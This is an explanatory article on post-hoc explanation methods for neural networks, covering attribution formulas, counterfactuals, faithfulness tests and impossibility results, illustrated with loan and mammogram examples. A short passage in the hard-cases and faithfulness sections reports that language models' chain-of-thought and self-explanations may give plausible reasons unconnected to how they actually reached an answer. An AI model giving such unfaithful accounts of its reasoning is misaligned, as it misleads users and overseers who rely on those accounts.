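# What post-hoc explanation methods contribute to understanding neural networks and to trust in them

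## What a post-hoc explanation is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from many examples. The people who train a network choose the procedure and the data, but not the rule the network ends up following, and they usually cannot work out that rule by looking at the numbers. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained network's output, produced by a separate procedure that does not change the network. It may be a score for each part of the input, a changed input that would have led to another decision, or a written reason. Research on such explanations is mostly called explainable AI. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project.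 Of these, 58.8% named trust, 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, and 52.9% named debugging models.

Suppose that a hospital runs a network on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. For one scan the network gives a high score for cancer, and a separate program lays a heatmap over the image, with one patch in red to mark the pixels that had most influence on the score. A radiologist may put four questions to this heatmap:

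1. What function does the model compute, that is, how does the score depend on the pixels?
2. How does the model compute it, step by step, on the inside?
3. What is true of the patient?
4. Should anyone rely on the score?

A heatmap bears most directly on the function the network computes. If the red patch matters, covering it should lower the score, and anyone who can run the model can check this. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, call this property causal validity. But a heatmap that passes the test still doesn't show the steps the network takes to get from those pixels to a label such as "husky". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a picture of a dog with two heatmaps, one showing the evidence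 for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same.

A feature can influence a score without being evidence of disease. If a classifier of tissue images relies on the edge of the slide, a heatmap that marks the edge is right about the model but useless for understanding the tissue. Innani and colleagues use a separate term, causability, for whether an explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make a similar distinction for physicists between understanding a model's workings and connecting them with what the field already knows. They add that making this connection requires some understanding of the workings.

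Reliance is different again because it concerns a decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention a heatmap that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but doesn't help with the risk factors, the diagnosis or the next step. They also concede that someone deciding only whether to rely on one particular output may not need an explanation that is true to the model. Many clinicians seem to agree. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European oncology society ESMO, called performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability only recommended.

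### Vocabulary and families

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers produce for a particular input. A gradient is the rate at which one number, such as the cancer score, changes when another, such as a pixel's brightness, changes by a tiny amount. A language model is a network that processes text in word-sized pieces called tokens. Most language models repeatedly compute which token is likely to come next.

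The alternative to post-hoc explanation is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few measurements, whose form a person can follow. A local post-hoc explanation concerns one output, for one scan or one loan applicant, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. Methods also differ in the access they need. Some only feed the model altered inputs and record the outputs, so they work even on a vendor's product whose weights the buyer never sees. These methods can be slow (Innani and colleagues cite thousands of runs per slide for one of them), and a blacked-out patch of tissue doesn't resemble real tissue, which distorts the result. Other methods use the gradients or activations and therefore need access to the model itself.

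By what they hand to the reader, the methods fall into five families:

- Feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its part in one output. The heatmap belongs here, as do the widely used methods LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input, preferably a small and feasible change, that would have altered the decision.
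- Example-based explanations show similar cases, and training-data explanations trace an output to the examples from which the network learned it.
- Concept-based explanations use terms that people already have, such as "necrosis" for a tissue image, and look for them in the activations.
- A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer.

Researchers and users favour different families of methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model sort 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based work made up 31% of the papers, feature attribution 18% and training data 2%. The categories overlap, and the model's sorting agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a small sample. Of the 34 people they surveyed, 70.6% had used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques. So feature attribution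 has lost its lead in research but is still the family that a doctor or an engineer is most likely to encounter.

### Hard cases

A post-hoc explanation requires a trained network, a separate procedure and an output to explain. Several common techniques do not fit this definition neatly. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for the opposite category. A method is intrinsic, or interpretable by design, if its interpretable parts are used in the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output.

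Explanations based on attention weights have been classed as both intrinsic and post-hoc. Attention is a step in most language models that mixes information from the different tokens of a text, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. Innani and colleagues class the weights as intrinsic, since the model computes them on its way to the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) classes pictures of them as post-hoc. Both classifications are defensible, because the weights are part of the model, but whoever draws the picture adds the claim that a heavily weighted word was a reason for the output. That claim can be false. Kadem and Zheng recount two experiments from 2019. Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily weighted words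 often had little effect.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Probing is post-hoc analysis because it applies a separate procedure to a finished network, but a probe does not by itself explain any of the network's decisions. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, although the model does not necessarily use it, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

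Sparse autoencoders raise a similar doubt. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list, in the hope that each feature will have one recognisable meaning. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify the technique as concept-based explanation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify it as mechanistic interpretability, which is research that tries to identify a network's internal parts and the causal steps by which they turn an input into an output. But they warn that many of the extracted features may have no causal role. Gao and colleagues note that the rewriting is also only approximate. A list of the features active on some input therefore describes a component of the network, but further evidence is needed to show that those features contributed to the output.

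The reasoning text, or chain of thought, that many language models write before they answer fits the category of post-hoc explanation least well. No separate procedure produces it, and it comes before the answer it is supposed to explain. Because a typical language model computes each token from all the earlier ones, the reasoning is also part of the input from which the model computes its answer, so it seems to belong to the computation itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues still list it with the post-hoc methods, and Madsen and colleagues observe that such text may describe a plausible reason unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. It is sensible to treat the text as a self-explanation whenever a reader takes it as an account of why the model answered as it did. Experiments are then needed to determine how far the answer depended on the text.

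### A disputed border

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", first used in public in 2020, to distinguish the analysis of circuits (connected groups of components inside a network) from saliency methods, which produce gradient-based heatmaps and were facing growing scepticism at the time. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings in current use. The strictest requires causal mechanisms inside the model, and the loosest covers the whole field of interpretability.

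Barez and colleagues define mechanistic work fairly strictly. It must engage with a model's internals and support its causal claims by intervening on them, which excludes attribution to the input. Kadem and Zheng treat mechanistic interpretability as a third field, beside post-hoc explanation and design. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likewise contrasts it with "purely behavioral or post-hoc explanations", and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes causal mechanism and falsifiability in its definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues, however, count mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc method, and Gao and colleagues also classify sparse autoencoders and causal interventions as post-hoc.

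Much of this disagreement is about what "post-hoc" means. It can mean that the analysis happens after training, which covers most mechanistic work. It can also mean that the analysis makes claims about inputs and outputs, which excludes mechanistic work. Moshkovitz and colleagues use the word in the first sense, but they mainly criticize methods that promise to be useful to stakeholders, not research on internals whose goal is scientific understanding. That is a good distinction to keep, so from here on, "post-hoc explanation" without qualification means a method that explains outputs to a reader, and work on internals is called "the analysis of components."

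### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it agrees with what the model does, on a stated test, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object that researchers often conflate the two, and they show how each can occur without the other. For example, if engineers train a text generator on reasons that people have written and then attach it to a classifier, it will produce similar reasons, but nothing in its training connects them to the classifier.

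Their other example is an imagined heatmap program for text that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to discount answers whose heatmaps highlight punctuation, and their decisions improve. Yet every heatmap is false as a claim about what influenced the classifier. An explanation can therefore help users decide when to rely on a classifier while misinforming them about the function it computes.

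An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. This is familiar in pathology, where a heatmap that highlights the edge of a slide may look absurd to a doctor because it is faithful to a bad model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible interpretation as one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. Explanations that are plausible without being faithful are a greater worry with language models, because these models learn from human writing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours plausible self-explanations.

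Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model and would need no explanation. Faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. A judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful reason for a defendant's risk score may be worse off than one who is given no reason. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, and they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

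### Rudin's objection

Rudin goes further and concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her central argument is that if an explanation agreed completely with the model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

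An explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, so a fitted model can use race to match the scores even if COMPAS does not use race, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that it doesn't.

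Rudin argues that models need not be opaque to be accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest equally well. This part of her case is strong, and it makes many post-hoc explanations unnecessary. The argument from complete agreement proves less. It rules out an explanation that is both simpler than the model and right about all of its behaviour, but not a true statement about part of that behaviour, such as that a particular applicant would have got the loan with a slightly higher income. Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on what the reader wants to know.

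A reply that is harder to answer is that some models, such as large language models, have no simple alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but write that there is no known way to make language models interpretable by design and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

Madsen and colleagues, of the developer Guide Labs, dispute the premise. Just before its output, their language model Steerling-8B has a layer that draws on a library of more than 33,000 concepts people can understand, and the score of every candidate token is an exact sum of contributions. They report results within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times as much computation, and a penalty for interpretability that does not grow with scale. These are the developer's own figures, and by Jacovi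 and Goldberg's rule, the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested like any other. Some of the prediction bypasses the concepts, and the exact sum covers only the last step. The layers that compute the concepts are those of a transformer, the standard design for language models, and anyone who wants to know how they arrive at a concept must still analyse them. If an interpretable model is one whose logic a person can understand, as Moshkovitz and colleagues hold, Steerling-8B is a partial answer to their claim.

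## What attribution and counterfactual methods compute

A partial explanation may be true without answering the reader's question, so it matters which quantity each method computes. The best-known methods can be defined in a few lines of mathematics, and a person can work out their results by hand for a small enough function.

Let f be the model. It takes d input features, x₁ to x_d, and returns one number, such as a score for cancer. The actual input is x, and the baseline x′ is the reference input for the comparison, such as a black image or an average loan applicant. The running example has two features:

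f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Suppose a lender grants a loan if at least one of two guarantors signs. Each guarantor is represented by a feature that is 1 if they sign and 0 if not, so f is 0 with no signatures and 1 with one or two. Feature values between 0 and 1 can stand for the probability that a guarantor will sign. If the two decide independently, f is then the probability that at least one signs. Both have signed, so the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). How much did each signature contribute to the approval?

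### The formulas

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the gradient of the output with respect to one feature while the others stay put:

gradient of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

In the example, the rate for x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 because the second guarantor has signed and x₂ is therefore 1. The function treats the two features alike, so the rate for x₂ is also 0.

Occlusion makes a large change instead of a tiny one. It puts one feature back to its baseline value and records the drop in the output:

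occlusion of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

The lender still approves without the first signature, so the drop is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0. For an image, the program typically slides a grey square across it and measures the drop at each position.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on them. A list z of ones and zeros describes each copy x_z, where 1 keeps a feature and 0 replaces it with a stand-in value. LIME then chooses the numbers w₀ to w_d that minimise

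Σ_z π(z) · [ f(x_z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d) ]²

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The slopes w₁ to w_d are the explanation, and the intercept w₀ is the fitted value when every feature is off. LIME usually also limits how many features get a slope, so that a person can read the result. The example has four possible copies, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four have equal weight, the best fit has slopes of 1/2 and an intercept of 1/4. It predicts 1.25 for the actual input, where the function is 1, and is also off by 1/4 for each of the other three copies.

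SHAP uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the others count as absent. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average amount by which feature i changes the output when the features are added one at a time in random order. A signature that comes first raises the output by 1, and one that comes second adds nothing, so each guarantor gets 1/2. An exact calculation needs the output for 2^d sets, more than a million for 20 features, so in practice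 programs estimate the sum or exploit the structure of the model.

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. In the example the line passes through the points (α, α), where the gradient for x₁ is 1 − α. This falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average is 1/2, and each feature gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method, wanted it to satisfy several axioms, which *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* restates. One requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom. If a function rises with x until x = 1 and is flat afterwards, its gradient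 at x = 2 is 0, even though the output there is higher than at the baseline of 0. Another axiom requires that any two networks with the same outputs for all inputs get the same attributions, even if they differ internally.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete, meaning their attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. In the example, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 − 0.

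Grad-CAM works on image networks whose layers produce maps, which are grids of activations that respond to patterns in different parts of the image. It takes one late layer and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every map. It averages the gradients over each map and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The heatmap is coarse because the grid has few cells (only 7 by 7 in some common networks), and it omits evidence against the class. It also depends on the chosen layer, because the gradients are computed with respect to that layer's activations rather than the pixels.

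For a counterfactual explanation, the program looks for the nearest input x* with a different decision:

minimise ‖x* − x‖ subject to decision(x*) ≠ decision(x)

The bars stand for whatever measure of distance the designer picks. If the guarantors can only sign or not sign, the nearest refusal to (1, 1) is (0, 0), so both signatures must be removed. Some versions of the method allow only one feature to change, and they have no solution in this example. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, distinguish a strong counterfactual, which is the nearest input with a different decision, from a weak one, which is any input with a different decision. The reader learns from a strong counterfactual that every closer input gets the original decision. Practical programs only search nearby, so they return weak ones.

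### Several correct answers

The table adds a second lender, who requires both signatures. That lender's function is x₁x₂, and the input and baseline are the same.

| Method | One signature is enough | Both are needed | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | How fast does the output change if this feature alone changes slightly? |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | How far does the output drop if this feature alone returns to the baseline? |
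| LIME, equal weights | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | How much does this feature add on average over the four combinations? |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | How much does this feature add on average over all orders of arrival? |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | How much of the rise along the straight line comes through this feature? |
| Counterfactual | remove both | remove either | What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? |

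Every entry is correct but easy to misread. The gradient and occlusion values are zero for the first lender because it could do without either signature as long as the other remains. The zeros do not mean that signatures play no part in the decision. The Shapley value correctly reflects that each signature is equally likely to be the one that turns a refusal into an approval, but it does not mean that losing one signature would halve the score. That loss would leave the first lender's score unchanged and reduce the second's to zero.

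The scores also discard information. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the slopes of LIME are the same for two lenders with very different rules. LIME's intercept differs, at 1/4 and −1/4, but a heatmap does not display it. Gradient and occlusion give the two lenders different scores, but one lender gets 0 and 0, as would a lender who approves everyone. These losses come from interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. When a model has no interactions or curves, all five attribution methods agree. For f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with the same input and baseline, they give 3 and 2.

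LIME's result also depends on how it weights the copies. Suppose each missing signature cuts a copy's weight to a third, so the four copies have weights 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9. The slopes for the first lender are now 1/4 each. As the weight concentrates further on the original, they approach 0, the value occlusion gives. How local LIME's explanation is therefore depends on a setting that someone has to choose, and that choice can affect the slopes as much as the model does.

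### Baselines and absent features

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the heatmap. The most visible assumption is the baseline. Suppose a score is income in thousands of dollars, and an applicant earns 50. Against an average applicant who earns 40, income gets an attribution of +10. Against a typical successful applicant who earns 70, it gets −20. The model and the applicant are the same, but the first attribution explains why she scored higher than average, and the second explains why she scored lower than those who succeeded.

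In the first lender's case, a baseline of (1, 0) gives both guarantors a Shapley value of 0, since the loan is already approved at the baseline and there is no difference to divide. If the comparison is instead with the average output over the four equally likely combinations, which is 3/4, each guarantor gets 1/8. For images with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients never gives credit to a black region of a mammogram, even if the model responded to its darkness, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is 0 for a black pixel.

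SHAP also needs a rule for handling absent features. Sarpong and Commey describe three common ones. The program can insert a fixed baseline value, average over the feature's values in the whole population (the interventional average), or average only over people who share the values of the features still present (the conditional average). The interventional and conditional averages are guaranteed to agree only if the features are statistically independent.

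Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for those with a low income, and ignores home ownership. In the data, half of the applicants have a high income and own a home, and the other half have neither. For a high earner with a home, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average. Interventional SHAP attributes all of this difference to income and none to home ownership. Conditional SHAP attributes 1/4 to each, because knowing that the applicant owns a home is enough to infer that the output is 1. Conditional SHAP is right about how informative each feature is about the output, but wrong if the reader wants to know which inputs the model uses.

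The interventional version looks better for that purpose, but it runs the model on people who don't exist, such as high earners without a home. A second model that read only home ownership would make the same decisions about every real applicant, yet interventional SHAP would give income 0 and home ownership 1/2. Günther and colleagues use the same weakness in a proof where the data lie on the diagonal of a square. They show that changing the function away from the diagonal changes the SHAP values without changing any prediction on real data.

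### Effects in the model and effects in the world

Occlusion is an experiment on the model that measures a causal effect, namely how much the output changes when one input is changed and the others are held fixed. Changing the corresponding thing in the world may have a different effect on the output. If an applicant takes a second job to raise her income, her free time, savings and job title may change too, and some of these may also be inputs to the model. The result also does not show that the feature causes the outcome the model predicts, such as repayment or disease.

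A feature can even have a large attribution without any statistical connection to the outcome. Suppose a thermometer reads 3 degrees above normal, 2 because of the patient's fever and 1 because of a warm room. A good model subtracts the room's excess from the reading and gets f = 3 − 1 = 2. With a baseline of zero for both features, Integrated Gradients gives the reading +3 and the room −1. These attributions describe the function accurately, but the room's temperature has nothing to do with whether the patient has a fever, and a doctor who inferred that warm rooms protect against fever would be mistaken. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it helps by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs by Kindermans, Wilming and their colleagues that gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations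 all give importance to suppressors.

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, concludes from such problems that explanation needs a causal model. He uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations that state how each variable arises from its direct causes and background factors. He lists six questions that explanations try to answer, about the data, the model and its decisions, and proves that the true causal model is enough to answer them all, assuming, among other things, that there are no unmeasured common causes or causal loops. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model's predictions, and that model is rarely available for loans or diseases.

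The argument is strongest where the explanation is meant to guide action in the world. The lender's statement that a larger account balance would have changed the decision becomes advice only with assumptions about what else will change while the applicant saves. Questions about the model alone need far fewer assumptions. A trained network is a causal system whose equations are all known, and Karimi treats its layers as the variables of that system. Testing how a pixel affects the score therefore doesn't require a theory of breast cancer.

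### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) proves that attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near the input. Many users make this inference, for example when they take a high positive score for savings as a sign that more savings would raise the output further.

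The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. The class of possible models must also be moderately rich, so that a model's behaviour near the input constrains its behaviour elsewhere very little. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Finally, some of the reference data must lie outside the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

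The core of the proof fits into an example with one feature, where the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0:

- Model A stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and then climbs steeply. It reaches 1 at the input and 2 at x = 1.1.
- Model B climbs from 0 to 2 by x = 0.9 and then falls steeply. It is back at 1 at the input and reaches 0 at x = 1.1.

The outputs of models A and B both rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, so by completeness the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell the models apart, so they will say "it will rise" with the same probability p for both. They are then right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. With more features, one builds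 such a pair of functions for each feature, adds the functions across features, and uses linearity to treat each feature separately. If the baseline is a population instead of a single point, one adjusts the functions far from the input until the averages match.

Users want attributions to describe a model's local behaviour, identify spurious features (those a model should not rely on) and provide recourse, which is advice on how to obtain a different decision. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to all three uses. Their theorem concerns how little a reader can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

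The attribution of 1 still correctly describes the difference between the input and the baseline, which is enough for someone who wanted to know only that. The theorem also concerns the worst case in a class of models. If the model is known to be linear, the attribution is the slope multiplied by the distance from the baseline, and the inference is sound. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient is +10 for A and −10 for B, so it separates the two models, at least for changes small enough that the slope stays the same.

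The simplest solution is to run the model on the inputs in question. At x = 1.05, model A gives 1.5 and model B gives 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their task precisely, and report that repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. But testing every combination of feature values can be infeasible, since a grid with ten values for each of 20 features has 10²⁰ points. Random sampling needs far fewer runs if an estimate is enough. With 100 random inputs from the neighbourhood, users can estimate the share for which the output rises to within about ten percentage points, however many features there are. Such a sample cannot rule out rare exceptions, though, and an applicant who receives only a letter from the bank cannot run the model.

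Training may rarely produce models like B, but a user who trusts the attribution for that reason is relying on knowledge about the model that the attribution did not supply. Milder reversals occur in more ordinary settings. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) plots SHAP values for models that predict heart disease. In one plot, the values for age rise with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, which suggests that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older. But when his age is increased and everything else is held fixed, the prediction falls. The plot shows only the share of the output that SHAP assigns to age, while a change in age can also alter the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

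Two related results concern correlated features rather than complicated functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it scores groups instead. In the first lender's case, the pair of signatures would get a single score of 1, which avoids the arbitrary division into halves. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about rankings. If two features carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate models may rank them in opposite orders. A ranking then cannot be both faithful to each model and the same for both, unless it leaves the pair unranked. How much this matters depends on the question. A scientist who wants to know which feature matters in nature should worry that a retrained model would give another answer. An auditor examining one model needs a ranking that is right about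 that model, even if a retrained one would rank the features differently.

### When a local explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues (2025) ask more generally what a reader learns about a function from an explanation at a single input x. They start with a class F of functions that the model might be, given what the reader already knows. Seeing the output at x narrows F to F_predict, the set of functions with that output. Seeing the explanation narrows F_predict to F_explain, the set of functions that would also have received that explanation at x.

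An explanation is informative, in their definition, if F_explain is less complex than F_predict and not merely smaller. The measure is Rademacher complexity, the ability of a set of functions to fit random labels:

R_n(F) = E [ max over g in F of (1/n) · Σ_k σ_k g(x_k) ]

Here x₁ to x_n are n random inputs, each σ_k is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E is the average over both (strictly, the maximum is a supremum). A set with a high value contains functions that match almost any pattern of labels. If the explanation doesn't lower that value, the remaining functions could still give almost any outputs on other inputs.

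If the reader knows that the model is linear, one output and one gradient determine the whole function. If the function can deviate from a straight line by tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at a point may reflect only the local wiggle, and it is no longer informative about the rest of the function. The same holds for the class of all differentiable functions, since one can change a function in a tiny region around x to give it any desired gradient there without changing its values at the sampled points. Limiting the steepness does not help on its own. One must also limit how fast the gradient changes, so that the slope at one point constrains the slope nearby.

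Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it averages the model's outputs over a large part of the input space. It is informative for trees of limited depth if n is large enough. Even in an additive model, a sum of functions of one feature each, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, the result is uninformative if the component functions can be arbitrarily jagged, because a correct value at age 43 does not constrain the value at 44. Counterfactuals are also uninformative over all differentiable functions, but they become informative when there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

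This result shows that a reader cannot extend a local explanation to other inputs without further knowledge, which a lone heatmap does not contain. Günther and colleagues go further and conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the simplicity of the function or the stability of the explanation. That conclusion is too strong for two reasons. Their measure concerns behaviour at randomly drawn inputs, so a fact about one exact point usually has no effect on it, yet a true counterfactual about such a point is still useful to an applicant who can reach it. Trained networks are also not arbitrary functions, and Günther and colleagues themselves cite findings that gradients are often noise in ordinary image networks but readable in networks trained to resist small disturbances.

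One remedy is to supply the missing knowledge along with the explanation. Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions of limited steepness, gradients become informative if the developer also guarantees a limit on how much the gradients vary within a stated distance of the input. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) likewise offers a guarantee for linear explanations that holds at every fixed input, whereas one that holds only on average over random inputs could fail for an individual applicant.

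Günther and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an "explanation card" for people without training in mathematics. In their main example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also do and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. Neither assumption follows from the counterfactual, which concerns a 32-year-old with exactly $14,000. The card therefore states a region in which the decision remains favourable. For a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice on the card is to save 100 Deutschmarks or more and not to open a checking account. Such a region makes the counterfactual informative in the formal sense, but it may be too small to be useful, so the card also has to give its size.

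For SHAP, the card combines attribution with direct queries. The program takes the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, varies the age of each, runs the model again and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes as a band around the SHAP curve. The doctor can read the curve as the approximate effect of age on the prediction for similar patients only if the band is narrow. It is wide for the patient whose predicted risk falls with age, so that patient's curve can't be read this way. All of these examples use tables of features with familiar names, such as age and savings. A stable region for a mammogram would need a range for every pixel, which would be hard to compute and even harder to explain to a radiologist.

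## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Few heatmaps come with the kind of guarantee that an explanation card gives, so researchers mostly test faithfulness by experiment, and the result depends on which experiment they choose. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods for models that process language and found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers loosely agree that a faithful explanation reflects the reasoning behind a prediction, but each team measures something narrower, and their scores are often not comparable.

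Even broad claims about faithfulness rest on one of these narrower definitions. *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, the abstract of a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls post-hoc explanations of large, normally trained networks unfaithful, meaning that a feature's score does not indicate how much the output changes when the feature is removed. Occlusion is always faithful by this definition because it scores a feature by that change. The Shapley values of 1/2 for the lender who needs only one signature are unfaithful, although they are correct as averages.

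### Deletion and insertion

A widely used family of tests removes features one after another. For an image, the deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value, such as grey, and run the model again.
3. Continue down the ranking and plot the output against the share of pixels removed.

A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall steeply at the start. The insertion test begins with a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes its curve rise early. For example, the model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ outputs 6 when every feature is 1. Deleting the features in the right order, by setting each to a baseline of 0, gives outputs of 3, 1 and 0, while the reverse order gives 5, 3 and 0.

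Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, use a version that combines both orders in one number, the Decaying Degradation Score:

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here n is the number of deletion steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the model still gives its original label after i steps of deleting the most relevant features first, and 0 if it doesn't. Lᵢ is the same for deleting the least relevant features first. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If the label survives three steps of deleting the least relevant features but no steps of deleting the most relevant, the score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13, or about 1.55. If the label also survives one step of deleting the most relevant features, the score drops to 0.55. The score therefore depends mostly on the first few pixels deleted.

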